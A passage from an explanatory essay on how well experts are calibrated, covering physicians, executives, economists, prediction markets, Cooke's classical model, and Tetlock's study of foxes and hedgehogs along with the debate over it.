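The officials' results probably differ from the Canadian analysts' underconfidence largely because the tasks were different. The officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions quickly, on subjects well beyond any one person's job. The analysts had time to think, and they wrote about one region for readers who would remember what they wrote. So the survey measures officials' first impressions, and their considered advice may be better. First impressions still matter when a commander has no time for anything else. On the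 same questions, the officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public whom the researchers recruited online.

One of the most extreme cases of poor calibration comes from physicians. In a 1981 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead asked nine doctors to estimate the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who came to a clinic with a cough. Chest X-rays then showed who had it. Of the patients the doctors gave about a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 20% had it.

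A doctor can make an error this large by reading the symptoms correctly but forgetting how rare the disease is. Suppose 3% of coughing patients have pneumonia, and a set of symptoms is eight times as common in those who have it as in those who don't. The symptoms raise the odds from 3:97 to 24:97, a probability of about 20%. A doctor who started from even odds would reach 8:1, or 89%. Caution could also play a part, since a missed pneumonia can kill and an unnecessary X-ray usually does little harm. But a cautious doctor can order the X-ray without raising her estimate above 20%.

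Finance executives know that share prices are unpredictable, but the ranges they forecast are too narrow. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each executive gave a range that should have had an 80% chance of containing the index's return over the next year, but the return fell inside the range 36% of the time.

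If yearly returns average 10% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, a well-calibrated 80% range runs from roughly −10% to +30%. A range that contains the return only 36% of the time is about 15 points wide, from 2.5% to 17.5%. An executive who gave the wider range might look as if she knew nothing about the market, even though her answer would be correct.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because the survey covered only about ten years and all the executives who answered in a given quarter were predicting the same return. A crash such as the one in 2008 put the actual return outside thousands of forecast ranges at once. The executives would have scored better in a calmer decade, though probably not 80%. Ben-David and his colleagues also found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the market tended to give narrow ranges for their own companies' projects,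 and that their companies invested and borrowed more. These executives may be bold in general, so the finding does not prove that narrow ranges cause the borrowing.

Professional economic forecasters are also too confident about quantities they study for a living. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey, asks economists how likely inflation, growth and other indicators are to fall within each of several ranges. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed more than 16,000 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). On average, the economists were 53% confident in their forecasts and were right 23% of the time.

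### Experts compared with other people

A badly calibrated expert may still be the best person available, depending on how well the alternatives perform. Researchers have compared experts with lower-status colleagues and with people outside their field.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether a person's standing among other experts predicts accuracy. They brought together 123 people, from near-beginners to eminent experts, in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, covering fields such as medicine, ecology and animal disease control. Each participant rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about the subject. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed or at least saw one another's estimates, and answered again.

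The participants agreed closely about who was expert. Their self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, even though in some workshops each person had introduced themselves for only about a minute. But the ratings did little to predict whose best guesses were close to the truth. The correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative number means that higher-status people tended to make smaller errors. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

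Status may still be of some use. The workshops were small, and with 20 people a correlation must reach about 0.44 in either direction to be significant. In the second round, five of the six correlations were negative, and the average, weighted by group size, is about −0.18. If that figure is right, status accounts for about 3% of the differences in accuracy. An outsider choosing between two panel members could use it to break a tie, but it would help only a little. The discussion was more useful, since people's answers generally improved after they saw what others thought and why.

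Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had online workers press the A and B keys as fast as they could under various incentives. Then they asked 208 academics who study decision-making, and several hundred students and other non-experts, to predict which incentives would produce the most effort. Pope (2017) wrote in a short summary that the academics did a "pretty good job" but by several measures did no better than the non-experts. In the full paper, *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope added that the academics came closer to the actual amounts of effort but were no better at ranking the incentives. Academic rank and citations did not predict accuracy, and the average of all the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics.

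Pope gives the example of a company choosing a website design. To find out which design will work best, the company only needs to know how they rank, so advice from people without special training may be just as good as the academics'. If it also wants to know whether the better design will earn back its cost, it needs the size of the effect, where the academics had an advantage.

Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test, reported in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In two tournaments, teams of social scientists predicted monthly figures for measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States. The first drew 86 teams, who forecast a year ahead. The second, six months later, drew 120 teams and let earlier entrants revise their forecasts. On average, the scientists were no more accurate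 than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that next month will look like this month, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

This result is less damaging to subject experts than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the typical team was compared with the public's combined forecast, in which many individual errors cancel out, and not with a typical layperson's. Second, teams with expertise in the particular subject they were forecasting did better than other teams, as did those that used simpler models and relied on past data. A psychologist who studies prejudice may be an expert on racial bias but close to a layperson on political polarisation.

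Experts were better calibrated than laypeople about the COVID-19 pandemic. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020 for four predictions about the end of that year. For each prediction, respondents gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the laypeople's only 12%. The experts also did better than the laypeople who were best with numbers. Both groups expected far too few deaths. The median expert predicted about 30,000 in the United Kingdom and the median layperson about 25,000, but the official count reached about 75,000.

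Specialised knowledge seems to help most when ordinary experience is a bad guide. In April 2020 few people had any sense of how an epidemic grows, whereas nearly everyone has some idea of how hard people work for money. But the experts' ranges, though better, still contained the true figure far less often than 75% of the time, so a minister who took them literally would have planned for too few possibilities.

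### Scoring experts before relying on them

If an expert's status is a poor guide to accuracy and experts tend to overstate their confidence, whoever consults a panel could test its members first. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to do this called the classical model, which he outlines in a 2016 article for Resources, a magazine about environmental economics. Along with the questions the organisers care about, the experts answer about ten questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

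For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These divide the possible values into four bands. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. To measure how far she is from this, Cooke adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bands, where s is the share of true answers that fell in a band and p is the share that should have, and multiplies the total by twice the number of questions. A standard statistical table (chi-square, with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into her score for statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

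The table gives the score for ten questions when the hits and the misses both divide evenly between high and low.

| True answers inside the expert's 90% range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.000005 |

An expert could get a respectable accuracy score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also measures informativeness, which is higher the closer together her numbers are. He dislikes the Brier score because it mixes accuracy and informativeness. Each expert's weight is her accuracy score multiplied by her informativeness score. The organisers use these weights to average the experts' probabilities, usually leaving out anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. Accuracy affects the weights much more than informativeness does. If one expert scores 0.83 for accuracy and another scores 0.002 with ranges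 twice as informative, the second gets about half of one percent of their combined weight.

In the studies that Cooke and his colleagues have collected since 2006, only about a quarter of experts pass this test by scoring at least 0.05, the usual cut-off in statistics, but most panels include at least one person who does. A perfectly calibrated expert would fail about 5% of the time. With only ten questions, passing is weak evidence of good calibration, but a score such as 0.000005 is hard to explain by bad luck.

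Weighting experts by score will always look good on the questions that produced the scores, so researchers set the weights using some of the known answers and test the combined forecast on the rest. The statistician Robert Clemen ran a version of this test in 2008 and found that weighting beat a simple average in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Abigail Colson and Cooke later found that it did so in 26 of 33 newer studies, a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. So weighting does appear to help on new questions. Much of the gain comes from narrower ranges, since an equal average spreads the probability over every value that anyone on the panel considers plausible. A client who cares mainly that the truth falls inside the range may find an equal average nearly as good.

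The method suits engineering and science, where there may be only ten people in the world to ask and no long record of their forecasts. The World Health Organization used it to study food-borne disease, with 74 experts who sat on 134 panels. The method depends on test questions that resemble the real ones. An expert who can estimate how fast a bacterium grew in last year's unpublished experiments may be less good at estimating how many people it will infect in a country that has never counted infections.

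### A million collective forecasts

Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University produced the largest benchmark so far, comparing 1,014,122 forecasts with what happened. They first described the work in a preprint, *The knowability of the future*, and the journal PNAS published it in 2026. The forecasts cover ten years and twelve subject areas, and come from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, and from Metaculus, which collects forecasts without trading. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and costs 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

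Taken together, the forecasts were very well calibrated. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, thinks nobody could improve on that, but an equally well-calibrated forecaster could do better by distinguishing more sharply between events that would happen and those that wouldn't. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They later became more accurate mainly because people got better at making that distinction. Gilead and his colleagues suggested in the preprint that the future may be knowable earlier than people assume. The early calibration supports the more modest claim that crowds recognize when they have little information.

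The forecasts were biased in some of the areas where governments might most want to use them. According to NEWSru.co.il, they were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Errors like these can cancel out in the overall figures. If half of the events priced at 60% are conflicts that happen 50% of the time, and the other half are election results that happen 70% of the time, the group as a whole looks perfectly calibrated, but anyone who used the 60% for a particular war would overestimate its likelihood. The officials at the defence colleges also tended to believe things that were false, so bettors may not be the only people who expect too much conflict.

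*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that the same price can imply different probabilities in different fields. On Kalshi, political events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time, and weather events at the same price about 69% of the time. Political prices stayed too close to 50% on both sites, so favourites were underpriced and long shots overpriced. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days before the result, but not earlier.

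This is a different fault from the one Gilead and his colleagues found in elections. If forecasts are too low on average, raising them all can improve them, but if they are too close to 50%, the high ones need to go up and the low ones down. The two results do not conflict, because a market could have both faults at once, and Le also groups all political contracts together, including those on government policy.

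These market prices show that forecasts about politics and war can be roughly as well calibrated as forecasts in easier subjects. If an individual expert does much worse, the difficulty of the subject is not the whole explanation. But the prices don't measure how well a typical expert would have done, because each price combines many people's opinions and some of the traders are experts themselves.

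### Whether feedback explains the pattern

The usual explanation for these differences is that experts become well calibrated when they often find out, quickly and clearly, whether they were right.

| Group | Confidence | How often right | When they normally find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters, temperature ranges | 75% | 73% | Within a day or so |
| Security officials, factual statements | 90% | 57% | Seldom |
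| British experts on COVID-19 | 75% | 44% | Eight months later |
| Finance executives, market ranges | 80% | 36% | A year later |
| Economic forecasters | 53% | 23% | Months to a year or more later |
| Physicians, pneumonia | About 90% | Roughly 20% | Often never |

The top and bottom rows fit well. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics will usually see the patient recover, whether or not the patient had it. The executives and economists fit less well, because they do find out whether they were right, and the economists have been answering the same survey for decades. But they can learn very little from one result a year, whereas a weather forecaster gets five in a week. After five years, an executive whose 80% ranges contain the actual result 36% of the time will typically have been right about twice. A well-calibrated executive would do that badly about 6% of the time,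 so the first can reasonably tell herself that she was unlucky.

The weather markets also partly support the explanation. Weather in the next two days is about as predictable as anything people forecast, and professional forecasters are well calibrated on it, but the traders' prices were too extreme. Easy questions therefore don't guarantee good calibration. The comparison is rough, though, since traders often bet on whether the temperature will pass an exact number, and professionals have computer models they can check against years of data.

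A table like this can't settle whether feedback improves calibration, because the fields differ in too many other ways. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and tomorrow's rain is easier to predict than next year's stock market. People are also more overconfident when they give ranges than when they answer yes-or-no questions. Doctors face worse consequences for one kind of mistake than for the other. Any of these differences could make weather forecasters look better calibrated, even if feedback had taught them nothing.

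Experiments avoid some of these problems by keeping the task the same. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers answer 200 questions at a time and showed them how their confidence compared with their results. Their calibration improved, mostly after the first session, but the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question. In the defence colleges, two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. Apparently people can correct much of their poor calibration just by learning about it, long before they could learn much about the subject from experience. Discrimination presumably takes longer to improve, because someone who lowers every 90% to 70% is no better at telling which statements are false.

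A proper test would take people from one profession and vary only the feedback. Researchers could ask several hundred doctors to estimate the chance of pneumonia in every patient with a cough, then X-ray all the patients, including those nobody suspected of having it. They would randomly assign the doctors to four groups. The first would get no results, the second would get a two-minute warning about overconfidence, the third would learn how each patient's X-ray turned out, and the fourth would also get a monthly chart comparing their probabilities with the results. After a year, the researchers would score all the doctors on new patients. If the third group became nearly as well calibrated as weather forecasters, feedback would explain much of the difference between the professions. If only the fourth group did, doctors would need someone to compare their estimates with the results for them.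 If the second group did just as well, the lack of feedback would matter much less than people think.

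## Tetlock's study of political experts and the dispute over it

Political experts seldom get clear feedback on their predictions, and few keep a record of them. In 1984, after the arguments over the Soviet Union, Tetlock began recording experts' predictions, and he published the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The book is the best-known evidence that experts who revise their views forecast better than experts who hold to a doctrine. People also cite it as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock says it did not show this.

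### How Tetlock tested the experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends, among them professors, government officials and journalists. Their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes them as highly educated, with an average of more than 12 years in their specialties. Until 2003, Tetlock asked them about subjects and parts of the world both inside and outside their fields.

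A typical question had three possible outcomes, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The expert rated how likely each was from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. For example, an expert might be asked whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or grow stronger at the next election. Another question might be whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

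This format probably explains why sources disagree about the size of the study. Tetlock gives 28,000 predictions and *Forecasting tournaments* gives about 29,000, but Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts. An expert who answers a three-way question makes one prediction but states three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. The smaller figure is a better measure of the amount of evidence because the third probability follows from the other two.

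In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, Tetlock sets two kinds of test for good judgment. An expert's beliefs should match what happens, and she should reason consistently and update her beliefs when evidence arrives. Tetlock measured both because an expert can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### Experts compared with chance, formulas and students

Tetlock's simplest benchmark was the "chimp", an imaginary forecaster who gives each of the three outcomes an equal chance. Extrapolation formulas predicted that whatever had been happening in a country would continue. The most elaborate formulas, autoregressive distributed lag models, predicted a figure from its own recent values and those of related figures. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the results on a combined scale where higher is better.

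| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Extrapolation, cautious version | 0.035 |
| Extrapolation, aggressive version | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| True frequencies for the whole period | 0 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Frequencies from the recent past, two versions | −0.025 and −0.045 |

As a group, the experts barely beat chance and lost to every formula that projected a country's own trend. The best models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. But the experts did as well as a method based on how often each kind of outcome actually occurred over the whole period, which nobody could have known in advance.

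The experts also did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, a result that Collins says commentators on the book rarely mention. So the study does not support the idea that an average citizen's guess is as good as an expert's. But experts did no better in their own fields than "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for experts answering questions outside theirs. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the point of diminishing returns at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. Beyond that, they think, a doctorate or even a Nobel Prize adds almost nothing to accuracy.

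Experts who know a fair amount can still score near chance. Suppose the right probabilities for three outcomes are 60%, 30% and 10%. An expert who states them has an expected Brier score of 0.18, averaged over the three outcomes, and the chimp has 0.22. A second expert correctly judges which outcome is most likely but says 90%, 5% and 5%. Her expected score is 0.23, worse than the chimp's, because her overconfidence raises it by more than her knowledge lowers it.

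Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when the experts he studied were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. They also predicted too much change. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that experts overpredicted rare events even more than dilettantes did.

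Tetlock then looked for what distinguished better forecasters from worse ones. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right made no significant difference, though moderates tended to do somewhat better than extremists. Well-known experts tended to be less accurate than obscure ones, but *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* calls this link mild and does not count it as statistically significant.

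Tetlock thinks the media prefer confident guests. In his example, a producer chooses between an expert who is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a fundamentalist coup and one who explains at length why not much will probably change. If producers usually choose the first, experts will become famous partly for the confidence that makes them inaccurate. Fame could also make people more confident, and a correlation cannot show which came first.

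### Foxes and hedgehogs

Thinking style had the strongest link to accuracy. Tetlock measured it with a questionnaire based largely on a psychological scale of "need for closure", a preference for firm answers over ambiguity. On the same questionnaire, the experts also placed themselves between Berlin's fox and hedgehog. Tetlock classed experts with a high need for closure as hedgehogs and those with a low one as foxes. The two groups overlapped, so the labels describe the ends of a scale more than two separate kinds of people.

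Gardner and Tetlock write that when explaining their forecasts, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" as they added reasons for one conclusion, while foxes often said "however". Hedgehogs also called far more events certain or impossible.

Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. On the combined scale, foxes did better than chance and hedgehogs did worse, so the experts' near-chance average combines two different results. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* adds that the best foxes explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, but comparing the best of one group with the worst of the other exaggerates the typical gap.

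Foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse, especially on long-term questions. Specialised knowledge may have seemed worthless on average because it helped foxes and hurt hedgehogs. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that experts with the hedgehog style use what they know selectively, to justify increasingly extreme predictions. For example, a hedgehog who has studied Saudi Arabia for twenty years can find many facts to support a prediction of a coup. She knows less about Peru, so her forecast there may be more cautious.

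The result calls for some caution because it could be due to chance. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* says the distinction came out of the data and that its link with accuracy was significant at the 1% level. The post names about nine factors that Tetlock examined. If none of nine unrelated factors had a real effect, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck would be about 9%. The risk is probably smaller here, because foxes were ahead on both short-term and long-term forecasts, and because the two groups also behaved differently when they were wrong.

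### What the experts did when events surprised them

Tetlock asked experts for the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule, and later compared how much they changed their beliefs with how much the rule required. When the outcome went against them, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%. Some hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed. According to LeCompte, when experts' forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%.

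These percentages can be applied to the earlier example of an expert who gives theory A a probability of 80% and sees its prediction tested.

| | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fails | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Prediction comes true | 92% | 87% | 90% |

Foxes reacted too little to both good and bad news about their theory, so their errors did not favour it. Hedgehogs accepted most of the good news and very little of the bad. If theory A is false and its rival is true, the prediction will fail 70% of the time, and one test should lower the expert's confidence by an average of 27 points. A fox's confidence would fall by about 16 points and a hedgehog's by only 3. Hedgehogs with a false theory can therefore go through several failures and feel that little has changed.

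The experts also made a mistake before any results came in. Someone who is 80% sure of theory A should allow for the chance that she is wrong. In the example, the event has a 90% probability under theory A and 30% under the rival, so her forecast should be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts, both foxes and hedgehogs, almost always gave the equivalent of 90%, as if their own view were certain to be right.

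Experts, especially hedgehogs, misremembered forecasts in ways that made it easier not to update their beliefs. After the fact, they recalled giving higher probabilities to what had happened than they actually had, and they recalled their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were.

### Seven defences of a failed forecast

Experts whose predictions had failed usually explained why the failure should not count against them. LeCompte lists seven such defences, any of which can be fair.

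| Defence | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|
| The conditions I set were not met | She stated the conditions beforehand, and events clearly did not satisfy them |
| An outside shock upset everything | The shock had nothing to do with her theory, and she would excuse a rival for the same reason |
| It nearly happened | There is independent evidence of how close it came, such as a referendum lost by a few thousand votes |
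| It will happen later | Her theory never implied a date, and she now commits herself to one |
| Politics is unpredictable | She said so before the result, by keeping her probabilities modest |
| It was the right mistake to make | She was recommending a precaution, and had kept that separate from her probability |
| It was bad luck | Her other forecasts at that level of confidence have come true about as often as she said |

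Several of these appeared in the debate about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was under way as Tetlock finished the book. Supporters of the invasion had predicted that American troops would find weapons of mass destruction. When none were found, some asked for more time, and some suggested the weapons had gone to Syria. Others said it had been prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein, given what anyone knew beforehand.

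That last argument can justify a decision, but it doesn't justify stating the wrong probability. A government may decide to act on a 20% chance that an enemy has such weapons, because the consequences of ignoring them could be terrible. An adviser who says 80% instead, to make sure the government acts, has made the decision for it. If she does the same about every threat, nobody can tell which ones she thinks are likely.

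The timing defence has a similar limit. An expert who gave a regime a 90% chance of falling within five years cannot say in year six that the date never mattered. If she thought it might take ten years, she should have given a lower figure for five. She may still be right that the regime will fall, but the missed deadline is evidence against her theory, and she should lower her confidence in it before she sets a new deadline.

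Bad luck is the easiest defence to check, if someone has kept a record. If an expert rightly thinks each of ten events is 90% likely, three or more will fail to happen about 7% of the time. With a hundred such events, the chance that thirty or more fail to happen is close to zero. Across thousands of forecasts, 30% of the events that Tetlock's experts thought 90% likely did not happen, so luck cannot explain their results as a group.

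Tetlock could at least check whether experts applied the idea of a near miss consistently, and mostly they did not. They asked for leniency when their own predictions had almost come true, but Collins reports that hardly anyone asked for it on behalf of a rival. LeCompte adds that hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as inevitable, but also to think that the recent events they had been forecasting could easily have gone another way.

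### The case Tetlock made for the hedgehogs

In 2011, Cochrane defended hedgehogs as better at conditional forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound that each of his arguments had already been considered in the book or in a later symposium. Tetlock had devoted one chapter of the book to the hedgehogs' best replies and another to the weaknesses of foxes.

Tetlock first considered objections to the scoring. Hedgehogs could argue that they had faced harder questions, so he adjusted for difficulty, but that helped both groups and left the gap in place. They could also argue that bold forecasts deserve more credit when they come true, so he gave extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100%. No reasonable bonus made up for the number of times hedgehogs were certain and wrong. Partial credit for near misses did narrow the gap, because hedgehogs had more misses to claim it for, but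 he could have closed it completely only by being implausibly generous.

Some hedgehogs objected that his questions covered too short a period, and said they understood the long-run direction of history. But the hedgehogs held many different ideologies and expected history to go in different directions, so at most a few could have been right. Others said they had never been trying to be accurate. One spoke of wanting to "woo dumb-ass reporters who want glib sound bites". This motive was no more common among hedgehogs than among foxes, and it was unrelated to how accurate their forecasts were, though it may honestly describe how some commentators make a living.

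When Tetlock averaged the forecasts within each group, the two averages were about equally accurate. The average fox forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs gain more from averaging because their mistakes are large and point in opposite directions. Suppose one hedgehog gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 10%. Whether or not it happens, their individual Brier scores average 0.41, but their combined forecast of 50% scores 0.25. For two foxes who say 60% and 40%, the individual scores average 0.26 and the combined forecast also scores 0.25.

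Tschoegl and Armstrong think this is how many clients already use hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, and noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possibilities as well as the most likely result. He suggests that their strategy was roughly to talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one. A hedgehog who moved towards the consensus would be useless to them, because they already had foxes for that. This explains why hedgehogs stay in business, but the strategy works only if the client finds two who are wrong in opposite directions. A minister who listens to a single charismatic hedgehog has nothing to offset that hedgehog's errors.

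Foxes, however, were more easily misled by detailed scenarios than the other experts were. Tetlock gave some experts a scenario exercise of the kind consultants recommend for opening people's minds. One version concerned whether Quebec would leave Canada. When the experts answered the simple question, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they must. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into detailed stories about elections, referendum results, economic downturns and the bitterness of the dispute. This time the experts' probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09.

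The experts then had to adjust their probabilities to total 100%. Suppose a fox first gave Quebec's separation a 25% chance. After imagining the ways it might happen, she gives those stories a total of 100%, and she gives the stories in which Canada stays together another 100%. When she halves everything to get back to 100%, her estimate for separation is 50%, up from 25%, although she has learned nothing new about Quebec. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed the stories that did not suit them and returned to their first answers. Foxes kept some of the change in their estimates, and their accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level.

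This result gives some support to the view that experts need a doctrine to protect them from distraction. The foxes' advantage came from considering several possibilities, and it disappeared when someone gave them too many. But LeCompte says there is limited evidence that the scenario exercise reduced accuracy, and such an exercise is unusual. On the ordinary questions, foxes had apparently stopped imagining alternatives before doing so hurt their accuracy.

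### Whether the test was fair

The economist Bryan Caplan, an admirer of the book, raised a more general objection in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*. Tetlock had tried to avoid questions his experts would find stupid. Caplan points out that experts find a question stupid when everyone in their field knows the answer, so Tetlock had left out the questions they were most likely to get right. In Caplan's view, the study shows that experts are overconfident about controversial matters but is not evidence against their settled findings. He worried that "crackpots" would use it to demand equal time for protectionism or intelligent design.

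Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that Michael Gove, a British politician who favoured leaving the European Union, cited his book during the Brexit campaign as a reason to doubt experts who opposed leaving.

Caplan also thinks the chimp was too hard to beat. Whoever chose 1.75% and 3.25% as the dividing lines for economic growth already knew roughly how fast economies grow, and the chimp benefited from that knowledge because it only had to pick one of the three ranges. If the question had been open-ended, someone who knew no economics could have given a wildly wrong answer, and the experts would have looked much better by comparison. The undergraduates' poor results support him, because they show that people without training can do much worse than chance even with only three outcomes to choose from.

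Caplan makes a strong argument against saying that experts know no more than chimps. It is a weaker defense of the experts as forecasters, because the extrapolation formulas had to answer the same hard questions and did better. It has no bearing on the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, because both were measured against the same benchmark. Caplan has not shown that experts are well calibrated about what they consider settled, and Tetlock's data can't show whether they are, because he left those questions out.

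In 2010 the journal *Critical Review* held a symposium for the book's fifth anniversary. Contributors disagreed about how Tetlock had erred. One argued that his methods badly underestimated experts, and that in many areas of public policy experts agree on a core of fairly reliable information. This contributor blamed much of the trouble on politicians, who pick the most extreme expert they can find and ignore what the rest agree on. Another thought Tetlock had been too modest, and that his technique of making experts consider uncomfortable alternatives could be applied to expertise in general, including science.

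Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who uses game theory to predict negotiations, argued that some forecasting models had beaten both experts and rival models. Tetlock had said that this record came from work for governments and businesses. Bueno de Mesquita answered that peer-reviewed publications contained hundreds of the forecasts, made before the outcomes were known. If so, holding to one big idea can produce accurate forecasts, at least when the idea is precise enough to calculate with. Bueno de Mesquita made a similar case in the 2011 debate and added that the CIA liked his work. Hanson replied in Cato Unbound that everyone already knew hedgehogs could win the approval of reviewers and clients, and that Tetlock's contribution was to check their forecasts against hard data.

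Tetlock has since accepted part of the criticism. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They also agree that the difficulty of the questions matters. A question doesn't reveal much about skill if it is impossible to answer, such as who will be the American president in 25 years, or obvious, such as whether Pakistan is more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb.

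The researchers searched forecasts left over from the original project for something in between. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers.

| | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
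| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists in nuclear weapons had a clear advantage, mainly because they were better at telling likely countries from unlikely ones. The specialists in secession and border disputes had none. So subject knowledge can improve political forecasts even 25 years ahead, but an outsider could not have guessed which group of specialists to trust.

The nuclear result rests on very little data. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their status. An expert who happened to be worried about those three would have looked highly skilled. The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, to take the "it nearly happened" defence seriously. The experts' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

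### Whether later tournaments found the same thing

The obvious way to check the fox advantage was to measure thinking style before collecting new forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock announced in 2011 that Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament would do this with 2,400 volunteers. *Forecasting tournaments*, published three years later, reports that actively open-minded thinking played a significant part in accuracy, but it does not compare foxes with hedgehogs in the new tournament. Later work has therefore supported the broader idea that open-minded people forecast better, but this does not directly repeat the original finding. Open-mindedness and a low need for closure are related, but a person could be willing to hear objections and still explain most of politics with one theory.

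The tournament also differed from the 2005 study in ways that could change the size of any fox advantage. Most of its questions were about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, whereas hedgehogs had done worst on long-term questions. The organisers also chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. A hedgehog who says 0% or 100% will lose many points on such questions, but she may also notice sooner that her certainty is lowering her score.

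The forecasters in the tournament also had more reason to be careful than the experts in the original study. Tetlock had promised those experts anonymity and offered no prize, and Collins suspects that they gave many of their answers without much thought. The tournament forecasters knew that their accuracy would be publicly compared with other people's. Tetlock thinks that even very opinionated hedgehogs become more cautious when they expect to be compared with their ideological rivals. If he is right, his 2005 results partly reflect how hedgehogs talk when they expect no such comparison, and the gap between them and the foxes should shrink when they do expect one.

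## Whether experts update enough, and whether updating makes them accurate

When events went against the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study, foxes made about 59% of the change that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs about 19%. Tetlock had to wait years to see whether events matched the experts' views. Later researchers worked faster by showing scientists and officials the results of new studies and recording how much their beliefs changed. Most of the evidence on whether people who update more are also more accurate comes from the forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015.

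### Psychologists and replications

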